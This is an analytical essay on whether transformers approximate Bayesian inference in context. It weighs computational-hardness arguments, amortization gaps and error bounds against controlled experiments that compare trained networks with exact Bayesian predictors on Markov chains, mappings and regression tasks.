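The number of features the guarantee requires grows quickly as the number of coordinates per example, d, increases. With α = 1, reducing the term m^(−2/d) to 0.01 takes 100 features when d = 2 and 10²⁰ when d = 20. Another proof might need fewer, but results from computer science show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can exist for some priors.

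These results concern Bayesian networks, which are probability models, not neural networks. A Bayesian network consists of a set of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and tables of conditional probabilities. Computing a posterior probability in such a network is NP-hard in general. A method that did this efficiently for every network could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems efficiently. Nobody has found an efficient method for those problems, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, restate their 1993 finding that approximating a posterior probability "in any sense" is also NP-hard when the tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

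A small example shows why. A logical formula has 20 true-or-false variables, each set by tossing a fair coin. Another fair coin, X, determines what turns on a light. If X lands heads, the light comes on when the formula is true. If X lands tails, the light comes on only when 40 further coins all land heads. The task is to find the probability that X landed heads, given that the light is on. If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the probability is 0. If at least one does, the odds in favour of heads are at least 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. So any forecast on the correct side of one half reveals whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard to decide for arbitrary formulas.

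In 2011, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, used such proofs against a common defence of Bayesian models of the mind. Critics had objected that the models' computations were too hard for a brain, and modellers had replied that the brain approximates them. Kwisthout and his co-authors answered that if the exact computation is intractable, the approximate one may be too, so modellers need to show separately that it is tractable. In computer science, an approximation algorithm also typically comes with a guarantee that its output is within some bound of the optimal value (Kwisthout, 2015). Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, considers it simply mistaken to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, given a reasonable understanding of approximation.

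The same objection applies to transformers, because the computation in one pass grows only moderately with prompt length. No general recipe for building transformers of moderate size can guarantee a good approximation for every prior and every prompt. Long training does not remove this limit if, as most theorists believe, circuits of moderate size cannot solve NP-hard problems. The unrestricted claim that transformers can approximate Bayesian inference is therefore false.

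Defenders can reply that the claim need not hold for every prompt. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, while training minimizes average loss over prompts drawn from the prior. If exactly one setting makes the formula true, the light comes on about once in two million trials. A network that answered wrongly on every such trial would have almost the same average loss as one that answered correctly. On this view, "approximately Bayesian" describes performance on typical prompts, which is what the gap to Bayes measures.

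I think the reply succeeds for the coins, urns and linear regressions of most experiments, whose posteriors are easy to compute.

It is less certain elsewhere, because typical cases can be hard too. Suppose the latent task is a secret 128-bit key, and the tokens are 1,000 bits that a cipher generates from it. The Bayes-optimal predictor loses at most 128 bits in total, because by then it has identified the key. If the cipher is secure, every efficient predictor loses about 1 bit per token, or nearly 1,000 bits in total, on almost every sequence.

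Whether a neural network can approximate Bayesian inference therefore depends on the prior. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference becomes tractable when each variable has few possible values and the graph has low tree-width (roughly, is close to a tree). Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable. Nobody can check such conditions for web text, because its prior is unknown.

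### The price of amortized inference

Training data can be easy to generate even when inference is hard. In the example of the light, one only has to toss the coins and record what happens. Amortized inference takes advantage of this, but it has to use the same weights for every dataset.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate this cost from another source of error. A variational autoencoder is a model of data with hidden variables, in which an inference network maps each data point to an approximate posterior. The approximation has to come from a fixed family, often the normal distributions. Let p be the true posterior for one data point, q* the best member of the family for that point, and q the member that the network chooses. Then

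KL(q‖p) = KL(q*‖p) + [KL(q‖p) − KL(q*‖p)]

The left side is the inference gap. The term KL(q*‖p) is the approximation gap, which remains even if the network outputs the best available q. The bracketed term is the amortization gap, which comes from using one network for all data points.

Suppose the true posterior is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, but the approximating family contains only normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The best member of the family has mean 2, and its approximation gap is 0.459 bits. If the network outputs a mean of 3 instead, the inference gap is 0.639 bits, so the amortization gap is 0.180 bits. A richer family would reduce the approximation gap, while adjusting the mean for this data point would remove the amortization gap.

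Later accounts differ about which gap matters more in practice. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) reports that Cremer et al. found that both gaps contribute significantly, while *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes the inference gap mainly to amortization. The latter paper also notes that an inference network with too little capacity widens the amortization gap on the training data, but that limiting capacity can help the model generalize to new data.

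A transformer that predicts the next token can output any distribution that gives every token some probability, so for a single prompt the approximation gap is essentially zero and the entire gap to Bayes is an amortization gap. The errors come from the mapping from prompts to forecasts, but limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimization can all distort that mapping, and the size of the gap doesn't show which is responsible. Wakayama and Suzuki's "approximation error", the part of the error due to having only m features, belongs to the amortization gap in this scheme.

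Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, drew hidden variables from a prior, simulated datasets from them, and trained a network to recover the full posterior from each dataset. A transformer reads the data, and another part of the network turns random noise into samples from the posterior, which lets it represent distributions with several peaks or long tails. Replacing this output with a normal distribution made the results clearly worse, as one would expect if the normal distribution introduced an approximation gap. Producing samples may also be easier than computing probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions can be sampled efficiently even though no efficient method can compute their probabilities.

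Reuter and colleagues compared the samples with exact posteriors where available, and otherwise with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but reliable sampling method. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The table gives average scores for the transformer and for the best of the variational methods, which fit an approximate posterior to each dataset separately.

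| Statistical model | Transformer, 50 synthetic datasets | Best variational method | Transformer, 17 real datasets | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The transformer came closer to the reference in every column, even though the methods it was compared with could adapt to each dataset, so amortization need not cause more error than a poor choice of variational family. But the scores for Gaussian mixtures are far from 0.5. For factor analysis on real data, the Wasserstein distance reversed the ranking, with 0.583 for the transformer and 0.251 for the best variational method. Reuter and colleagues suspect that a numerical problem with the measure caused this reversal. The transformer remained accurate under small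 shifts away from the training distribution but became less accurate under larger ones. Training it also took far more computation than running the sampler would have.

These networks learned from examples of the hidden variables themselves. The results show that a transformer can learn to output good approximate posteriors, but they don't show that ordinary training on tokens, which never reveals the latent task, leads it to form them.

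### The same rate without attention

If the Bayesian target comes from the training objective, other kinds of network should approach it too. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for classification in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*. They compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of feed-forward layers without attention. In this paper, the perceptrons receive the entire prompt as a single list of numbers.

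They measure error by the KL divergence between the true class probabilities given the prompt and the network's forecast, with a cap on extreme values. This is essentially the gap to Bayes. They bound it by the sum of an approximation error, a term for the network's complexity, and the amount by which the training loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Wakayama and Suzuki set that last amount to zero, whereas Liu and colleagues keep it in the formula but assume it is small.

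For both architectures the bound shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

T^(−2β/(2β + D))

where T is the number of training tasks, β measures the smoothness of the true probabilities, and D is the number of coordinates in the whole prompt. The rate is minimax optimal, which means that no method can guarantee a faster one for all functions of that smoothness.

Because D counts the whole prompt, the guarantee gets worse as prompts get longer. With one numerical input, two classes and β = 1, a prompt with five examples and a query has D = 18, and halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many tasks. With ten examples, D is 33 and halving the bound takes about 185,000 times as many. Wakayama and Suzuki avoid this growth by averaging over examples. The optimality claim covers functions that depend on the order of the examples, so it doesn't show that the rate is the best possible for exchangeable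 data.

The shared rate supports the view that near-Bayesian behaviour comes more from the training objective than from attention. The log-loss derivation does not assume a transformer, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Tong and Pehlevan in which multilayer perceptrons matched transformers on synthetic in-context tasks. A close match to Bayes is therefore weak evidence for any inference mechanism specific to transformers.

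But two networks with the same rate can still perform differently at a given size. The constants can differ, and the theorem lets both networks grow with the number of tasks and assumes they train equally easily. Reuter and colleagues found that a multilayer perceptron did significantly worse than a transformer of the same size at reading their datasets. The objective determines which forecasts a network approaches, while the architecture affects how close it gets with given resources and which errors remain. If so, we should learn more about a transformer's architecture from where it departs from Bayes than from where it agrees.

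## Controlled experiments in which the Bayesian ideal predicts the model

Unlike error bounds, an experiment with a known prior can measure how close a particular trained network comes to the Bayesian ideal. In the experiments described here, the Bayesian prediction usually fits the network well. That fit is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account if a simpler rule would have predicted the same thing.

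### Curves that were not in the training set

Müller and colleagues ran an early set of these experiments in 2024. Their transformers received up to 100 noisy points from a curve and predicted its height at other positions. Each prior contained a large but finite set of curves, so the exact prediction was a weighted average over all the curves.

One experiment trained a transformer only on step functions, which jump from one level to another at a single position. Given points along a smooth slope, the transformer predicted a smooth curve. The exact posterior's prediction is also smooth, because the average of many steps at different positions rises gradually. This is weak evidence that the transformer is approximately Bayesian, since almost any smoothing method would also produce a smooth curve.

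In a more informative experiment, the training curves were sine waves of a single frequency that differed only in horizontal offset, and the test points came from a sine wave of a different frequency. No offset fits these points well, so the posterior spreads over many offsets, and the average of the corresponding waves is nearly flat. The transformer also predicted a nearly flat line, whereas a method that interpolates between neighbouring points would have followed the test wave.

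A transformer trained on a mixture of sine waves and sloped straight lines could predict a gently sloped sine wave, which belongs to neither family. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which Yadlowsky and colleagues considered such combinations impossible. These combinations follow directly from Bayes' rule, because the posterior can put some weight on the waves and some on the lines.

The transformer also reproduced the Bayesian prediction in a case where that prediction is poor. After training on functions with a single step up or down, it received points from a curve that rises and then falls. An equal mixture of one upward and one downward step would fit the points perfectly. But each step fits part of the data very badly, so both get almost no posterior weight. The exact Bayesian prediction and the transformer's were both much too flat.

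With the sloped sine waves, however, the transformer's predictions diverged from the exact posterior's as the number of points grew. The exact posterior, which had been a useful mixture, concentrated on a wrong curve, while the transformer kept predicting a sloped sine wave. The transformer had trained on inputs of that length, so unfamiliar length can't be the reason. Müller and colleagues count the difference as an approximation error and don't explain it, although the transformer's answer was arguably better.

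### Agreement to a thousandth of a bit

These comparisons rest mostly on plotted curves, but *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* quantifies the agreement for tasks with a known posterior. In one task, every sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. The network receives input-output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the entropy of that forecast to within 0.003 bits on average. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the Bayesian forecast and the transformer's, which was about 0.001 bits for new inputs.

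There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network can't have memorized them. It doesn't need to represent them either, because spreading the probability evenly over unused outputs gives the exact Bayesian forecast and requires only a list of used symbols.

A second task has no such simple shortcut. The symbols come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and each state has its own probabilities of producing each symbol. A header at the start of the sequence gives these probabilities. Predicting the next symbol requires updating the probability of every hidden state after each observation. The transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 20 symbols. It rose to 0.013 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50.

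The results are less clear when the paper compares architectures. A second transformer of about the same size, trained for that comparison, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, more than 600 times the first one's. Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention, did better, with 0.024 bits. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had an error of 0.41 bits, although it had matched the others on the mapping task. The paper attributes these differences to the architectures supporting different "inference primitives". But it tests each primitive with one task, so its classification of the architectures largely restates their results.

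Good agreement at the training length also doesn't guarantee good agreement on longer sequences. The same researchers trained a transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, which is large given that the entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits.

*Universal priors* (2026) treats transformers' errors at unfamiliar input lengths as a modified form of Bayesian inference. Its transformers do empirical Bayes, the statistical problem of estimating many quantities whose common prior is unknown. At lengths not used in training, the paper compares their output with "α-posteriors", obtained by raising the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior and α = 1/2, three heads and one tail count as one and a half heads and half a tail, so the predicted probability of heads falls from 0.667 to 0.625. The paper derives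 this form from a specific model of how transformers generalize across lengths, and reports that it fits the experiments well. Deriving the form is better than choosing it after seeing the errors, but comparing several values of α still leaves some room to fit the results.

### Sources with shared structure

In the mapping task, the forecast depends only on the list of used outputs. Feder and Urbanke wanted sources in which evidence from one part of a sequence improves predictions in another. Apart from coins, all their sources are Markov chains, with up to 64 tokens. Each token has a transition row, which lists the probability of each possible next token.

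In the product sources, each token encodes a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. The code that turns pairs into tokens is either fixed across sequences or new in each one. In the shared-base source, all 64 rows are distorted copies of one unknown distribution, so observing what follows one token helps predict what follows another. A setting L controls the distortion. At L = 0 all rows are identical, and as L rises, each row puts more probability on a few tokens of its own. The uniform-base source is a control in which the common distribution is known to be uniform. A final condition mixes three of these families without revealing which one produced the sequence.

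They computed the Bayes-optimal predictor exactly where they could and numerically otherwise, with error bounds of at most 0.0023 bits for the shared-base sequences. The smallest transformer, used for coins, had two layers and 117,000 parameters, and the largest had eight layers and 26 million parameters. Each trained on between 1.3 million and 25.6 million fresh sequences.

The table gives the largest gap to Bayes per token at the tested lengths and settings. Two values separated by a slash come from two training runs.

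| Source | Two layers | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fixed code | 0.124 | 0.044 / 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs, new code in each sequence | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.025 / 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.037 / 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | 0.217 / 0.220 | 0.0066 / 0.0052 (eight layers) |
| Mixture of families, first four tokens | 0.0197 / 0.0190 | 0.0080 / 0.0067 (four layers) |

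For coins, the total gap over 256 predictions was about 0.002 bits, close to the sampling error. The Bayesian predictor also gave a good estimate of how much data a transformer would need. With the fixed code, Feder and Urbanke set three targets for excess loss (the loss above that of a predictor that knows the source exactly) in each of four settings. The two-layer transformer reached the target at the same tested length as the Bayesian predictor in six of the twelve cases and needed about a fifth more tokens in the other six.

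### Four tests beyond the learning curve

A network that minimizes its training loss should have a small gap on its training distribution, whatever method it uses. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what the Bayesian predictor would do in four further situations and compared the transformers with it.

| Test | Quantity, in bits | Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
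| Both components change | Increase in loss after 1,024 tokens | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| First occurrence of a token | Saving over a uniform forecast after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Use of token order, L = 3 | Gain after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

For the first test, they took the transformer trained with the fixed code and randomly relabelled the tokens of each test sequence. If one reads the new labels with the old code, the two values in each pair are no longer independent. The Bayesian predictor can't adapt to this, because its prior gives zero probability to any source whose components depend on each other. Even with unlimited data it keeps losing

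H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

bits per token. U and V are the two values that the old code assigns to the current token, U′ and V′ are the values for the next token, and H is entropy. In the setting with more concentrated rows, this limit was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens the Bayesian predictor was still slightly above it at 2.299, and the two-layer transformer was at 2.309. With the original labels, the transformer's excess loss was only 0.066 bits.

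A persistent loss of this size is good evidence that the transformer treats the two components as separate. It is weaker evidence that the transformer is Bayesian, because any predictor that fits the components separately and comes to rely on observed frequencies would approach the same limit, whatever its prior. The prior matters more in short sequences, where the transformers matched the Bayesian predictor less closely. After 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the four-layer transformers' loss was about 0.062 bits higher.

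The second test is the change of rules described earlier, in which two changes should add twice as much loss as one. Feder and Urbanke report a predicted increase of 0.345 bits, which is double the transformer's own increase after a single change. Only the factor of two in this prediction comes from Bayes' rule. The Bayesian predictor's own increase was 0.355 bits.

The doubling shows only that the transformer keeps the components separate. The speed of recovery is a more specific test of whether the transformer matches this Bayesian predictor, which assumes the rules never change and so keeps pooling old and new data. A predictor that detected the change and discarded the old data would recover faster. The transformer adapted as slowly as the Bayesian predictor. After 1,024 tokens, 768 of them under the new rules, the transformer's excess loss was 0.416 bits and the Bayesian predictor's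 was 0.417.

The third test concerns a token that has just appeared for the first time, so the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the uniform-base source, the Bayesian predictor therefore gives all 64 tokens equal probability. In the shared-base source, it can use the rows of other tokens. Transformers trained on each source came close to the Bayesian predictor. With L = 1, an eight-layer transformer trained on the shared-base source had a loss 0.793 bits lower than a uniform forecast, compared with 0.799 bits lower for the Bayesian predictor. The uniform-base transformer's loss was within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform forecast's.

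The transformers weren't simply predicting each token in proportion to how often it had occurred so far. At L = 8 and 64 tokens, that counting rule lost 0.211 bits more than Bayes, with a standard error of 0.049, while the two eight-layer transformers lost 0.012 and 0.007 bits more. Only 57 of the 256 test sequences qualified for this comparison, however. At L = 1 and four tokens, the counting rule did as well as Bayes, so short sequences couldn't have distinguished the two.

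The last experiment tests when a network benefits from copying, meaning raising the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of four-layer transformers, one on ordinary shared-base sequences and one on the same sequences with everything after the first token shuffled. Shuffling preserves token frequencies but destroys information about which token follows which. The difference between the two networks' losses on ordered sequences therefore measures how much the first network gains from order. Feder and Urbanke compared this gain with the corresponding difference between the full Bayesian predictor and one that uses only frequencies.

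At L = 2 and L = 3, both the transformers and the Bayesian ideal had a positive gain within the first few tokens, and the gains were about the same size at most of the lengths compared. At L = 0, order carries no information, so looking for it can only do harm, and both had a small loss. But after 32 tokens the transformers lost 0.067 and 0.061 bits in the two runs, about twice the Bayesian loss of 0.031 bits.

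Together these tests rule out several simple alternatives to the Bayesian explanation, including plain token counting and any method that quickly forgets old data. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that the tests don't show that the network computes a posterior.

A further control with coins matched the Bayesian prediction less well. The transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 was almost perfect on coins from its prior. Feder and Urbanke then tested it on a coin whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. After 228 tosses, its average loss was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's. A typical sequence has about 106 heads by then, whereas the training coins almost always give close to 46 or 182. The Bayesian predictor with the two-point prior still strongly favours 0.2 at that stage, and the transformer apparently favoured it less. The transformer trained on the uniform prior,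 where such counts were common, stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian predictor in the same kind of test. The departure from the Bayesian predictor therefore appeared again on histories that are rare in training, but their rarity doesn't explain its direction or size.

### When a small network ignores the hidden code

The most revealing source changes its code with every sequence. Each of its 16 tokens stands for a pair, with two possible first values and eight possible second values. The Bayesian predictor sums over all 259,459,200 codes that differ in a way that matters. Over 1,024 predictions, its total loss is 27.5 bits higher than that of a predictor that is told the code. Identifying the code takes 27.95 bits, so by the end the Bayesian predictor has almost identified it.

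The coarser Bayesian predictor ignores the pairs. It treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain and gives each row of the transition matrix an independent uniform prior. The table compares both predictors with the transformers.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian predictor | – | 0.038 |
| Bayesian predictor without pairs | – | 0.124 |
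| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 / 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 / 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 / 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 / 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 / 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers end close to the coarser predictor, and the eight-layer ones close to the full predictor. The small networks may also be Bayesian, but for a simpler family of sources. If so, their deviation from the full ideal would have a definite form, and one could compute in advance how much worse their predictions would be.

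The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the comparison uses only average losses. A stronger test would measure the divergence between the small transformer's forecasts and the coarser predictor's on the same sequences.

With four times as much training, one of the two-layer transformers also went slightly below the coarser predictor's 0.124 bits, to 0.120. This doesn't prove that it found some of the pairs. A uniform prior over 16 tokens doesn't reflect that each true transition row is a product of two smaller distributions, so a predictor with a better prior for single rows could beat 0.124 bits without pairing anything.

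The four-layer transformers fit the idea less well. After the same amount of training, one run had an excess loss of 0.107 bits and the other 0.056, and neither value corresponds to a named family of sources. One could probably construct a family to match each value afterwards, but that wouldn't explain the results.

No one predicted the two-layer result either. Bayesian theory can be used to calculate how much ignoring the pairs worsens predictions, but it doesn't imply that a two-layer transformer will ignore them. To explain the result, Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that a network needs one layer to count what follows each token and further layers to compare those counts and group the tokens into pairs. They haven't looked for such a computation inside the networks.

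The main comparison, between two and eight layers, changes both model size and the amount of training, but results from the intermediate models partly separate their effects. With 6.4 million sequences, going from two to four layers reduced the excess loss by 0.034 and 0.058 bits in the two runs. Giving the two-layer models four times as much training reduced it by only about 0.014 bits. So size seems to matter more than training here. But the models with more layers were also wider (0.5, 3.4 and 26 million parameters), so the improvement may not be due to depth.

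Even the eight-layer models were closer to the Bayesian ideal at some points in a sequence than at others. Their gaps were 0.025 and 0.022 bits after 256 tokens but about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke point out that after 256 tokens the posterior is neither spread evenly over the codes nor concentrated on one. The forecast then depends on a weighted sum over many codes, which is probably the hardest part to imitate.

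### A clearer case of a coarser predictor

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports a deviation that can be checked more closely. Half of the sequences use an arbitrary one-to-one mapping among 16 symbols. The other half use a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps round from 15 to 0. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.995, and the Bayesian forecast has an entropy of 0.056 bits. If all one-to-one mappings were equally likely, the entropy would be 3.70 bits.

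When the tokens were plain integers, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to recognize rotations, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When the researchers instead relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a header that gave their order, the error was 1.28 bits. The network still ruled out outputs that had already appeared, but it never learned to favour the rotation. An exact Bayesian predictor would do the same if its prior contained only arbitrary mappings.

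Their formulas let us calculate such a predictor's error if we assume that half of the test sequences are rotations, as in training.

| Number of symbols | Measured error, in bits | Calculated error of a predictor for arbitrary mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 2.30 | 2.29 |

The coarse predictor matches the network well with 16 or more symbols, without any fitted parameters. This match is stronger than the one in Feder and Urbanke's experiment because the same predictor matches the network at several problem sizes. With eight symbols, though, the network did better than the coarse predictor.

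One possible reason is the rotation by zero, which a network can recognize without the header because it leaves every symbol unchanged. A predictor that handled this case correctly and treated all other sequences as arbitrary mappings would have an error of 0.64 bits with eight symbols, close to the measured 0.63. With 16 symbols its error would be 1.20 bits, and larger transformers had errors of 1.17 to 1.20. But with 32 and 64 symbols, its errors of 1.73 and 2.25 bits would fit the measurements less well than the simpler account does. This explanation was also proposed after the results were known, so it needs a direct test on sequences with that rotation.

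Unlike with Feder and Urbanke's hidden code, more capacity hardly helped. Dalal and colleagues made the network 112 times larger, with 316 million parameters, and the error fell only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. Training a 25-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps made no difference either. A separate transformer learned to use the header to translate the symbols into integers with 100% accuracy. When the task was to translate a symbol, add a number and translate back, accuracy reached only 18.6%, against 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty therefore seems to be combining translation with addition.

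Dalal and colleagues inferred from this failure that a transformer can recognize a class of mappings only if it can check the defining property directly from the tokens. They then tried mappings that swap symbols in pairs, so that if *a* leads to *b*, then *b* leads to *a*. One can check this property whatever the symbols are called, and the transformer's error was only 0.009 bits even with new labels in every sequence. In a further control, they used one arbitrary relabelling for all sequences. The error on rotations was also 0.009 bits, which showed that the tokens needn't be integers.

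The condition thus correctly predicted the success with swapped pairs, although it was formulated to describe the failure with rotations. It also indicates when a network will fall back on the coarser predictor, which can't be determined from that predictor alone. It remains unexplained why training fails to join two operations that the network can learn separately.

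## Controlled experiments in which the deviation is the finding

A network's error curve can be close to the Bayesian one and still differ enough to matter to anyone who needs high accuracy. Joo and Klabjan measured that difference by counting examples.

The prompts list noisy points from curves made of sine and cosine waves. Each curve has a random maximum frequency between 1 and 10 and a random Gaussian weight for each wave. Three noise levels and three weight scales make nine settings, with a separate 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained for each. The reference is Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each of the ten possible maximum frequencies and averages the ten predictions, weighted by posterior probability. Because it uses the true noise and weight variances, no predictor has a lower expected squared error.

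The table shows the number of examples the transformer needed divided by the number the reference needed, averaged over the nine settings. A higher quantile is a more demanding error target.

| Target (quantile of the transformer's own results) | Examples needed, on average | Ratio to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | at most 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 50 | between 1.1 and 1.2 |
| 0.7 | more than 50 | about 1.2 |
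| 0.99 | more than 50 | about 1.45 |

Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with less computationally demanding statistical methods that select one maximum frequency and ignore the rest. For easy target error levels, the transformer needed the fewest examples in every setting. For the hardest targets, it failed to reach the target in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed. But some of those targets were error levels that only one of the statistical methods had reached, so some failures were inevitable.

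### Is the inefficiency intrinsic?

Joo and Klabjan explain the rising ratio by splitting the transformer's avoidable error into two parts, much as Wakayama and Suzuki do. One part is the error that the Bayesian predictor also makes, which shrinks with every example. The other is the gap to Bayes, which they call the excess risk. If the excess risk never falls below some amount Δ, the transformer needs enough examples to bring the Bayesian part down to q − Δ before its total error can reach q. They prove that the additional examples, beyond those the Bayesian predictor needs to reach q, must together supply more than Δ of information about the next output. Later examples usually supply less information each, so the number of additional examples grows as q gets smaller.

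As in the earlier coin example, a constant excess is enough to make the ratio rise, even if the network handles long prompts no worse than short ones. The experiments suggest a roughly constant excess. The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the reference stopped shrinking after a few examples. The same happened with a crude ensemble that always gives the ten frequencies equal weight, while the difference kept shrinking for the methods that select the most probable frequency.

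The training prompts contained 50 examples and the test prompts up to 100. The transformer reached the 0.6 quantile at about 50 examples, so within the trained length it needed roughly 10% to 20% more examples than the reference. The 1.45 figure comes from targets that it reached only on longer prompts. Joo and Klabjan reply that the error curves show no obvious break at 50 examples, except in two settings with high noise relative to the signal. That is reasonable evidence against a sudden failure, but the unfamiliar length could still add error gradually. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a bound on excess risk that treats training and test lengths separately, but this bound too covers only test prompts no longer than the training prompts.

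In one setting, they also trained on prompts of 100 and 200 examples. The excess risk fell, especially on long prompts, so the 50-example limit had caused part of the shortfall. Larger models also had lower excess risk. The final training loss was 1.36 for a half-size model, 1.19 for the standard one and 0.99 for a double-size one. But they report a loss of 1.06 elsewhere for what appears to be the same standard model, so differences between runs may account for much of this improvement. All of these models still had some excess risk on long prompts.

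Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency of in-context learning (ICL) is "intrinsic to the ICL mechanism itself". I don't think their theorem supports this, because it assumes that the excess risk stays above Δ, which is what needs explaining. Bayesian model averaging is a fixed function of the prompt, so a network that computed it exactly would learn in context with no inefficiency. The excess can also shrink with context, as it did in the eight-layer transformers of Feder and Urbanke. They attribute such gaps to limited depth, width and training, and say the gaps disappear only as those resources grow. Joo and Klabjan's results fit that explanation equally well, although neither account predicts the size of the plateau.

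### The gradient-descent conjecture

Earlier work had drawn a more favourable conclusion from the same family of curves. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, found that 12-layer transformers matched the Bayesian predictor, or strong substitutes for it, on many regression tasks. They compared errors at each prompt length, which makes a small excess easy to overlook.

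Panwar and colleagues' clearest test used linear functions with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was 3 in half of the functions and −3 in the other half, and the rest came from a normal distribution. They asked the transformer for predictions at 20 further inputs and solved for the coefficients implied by those predictions. At every prompt length, these were almost identical to the Bayesian ones. Explaining this result doesn't require a separate stage in which the network recognizes the group before solving the problem, since averaging the two groups' predictions by posterior probability does both.

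The experiments also varied the prior. A transformer trained on curves that contained all frequencies equally showed no preference for low frequencies in short prompts. One trained on a mixture in which low frequencies were more common did prefer them, and one trained on a mixture biased towards high frequencies showed the opposite preference. A general preference for simple functions would not explain this reversal.

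Small networks seemed to depart from the Bayesian prediction. Panwar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers with one or a few layers behaved like gradient descent on linear regression. Gradient descent starts with a guess at the coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most rapidly reduces the squared error on the examples. In these transformers, each layer performs one adjustment while the network's weights stay fixed. Panwar and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may be "the best approximation to Bayesian inference within the capacity constraints", but they ran no experiments to test this.

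### What eight steps leave behind

If the conjecture is right, a limit on depth should predict which errors a network makes. Suppose the outputs contain no noise and depend on two independent inputs with variances 1 and 0.1. Gradient descent starts with both coefficients at zero. In a long prompt, each step multiplies the remaining error in a coefficient by

1 − ηλ

where η is the step size and λ is the variance of that input. With η = 1, the factors are 0 and 0.9. The first coefficient is exact after one step, but after eight steps the second still has 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its original error. An exact Bayesian predictor with a Gaussian prior needs only two examples to find both coefficients. An eight-layer network that performed these steps would therefore respond correctly to the first input and too weakly to the second, and extra examples would not help it.

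A trained network need not use a step size of 1. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses transformers with linear attention, which omits the usual normalization of attention weights. It shows that when all inputs have the same variance, training a network with L layers amounts to choosing the best step size for L steps of gradient descent. In the example above, if the two coefficients have equal prior variance, the best single step size for eight steps is about 1.62. This leaves 2% of the error in the first coefficient and 24% in the second, so the errors are smaller but still concentrated on the low-variance input.

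Whether this pattern appears depends on the training data. If the input variances are the same in every prompt, the network can store them in its weights and use a step size of 1 for the first coefficient and 10 for the second. A single layer then removes all the error on long prompts. But if the two variances are swapped at test time, each layer multiplies the error in the second coefficient by 1 − 10 × 1 = −9. The Bayesian solution to the noise-free problem does not depend on the variances. When the directions of high and low variance change at random between prompts, Bordelon and colleagues find that training leads to ordinary gradient descent, which needs depth.

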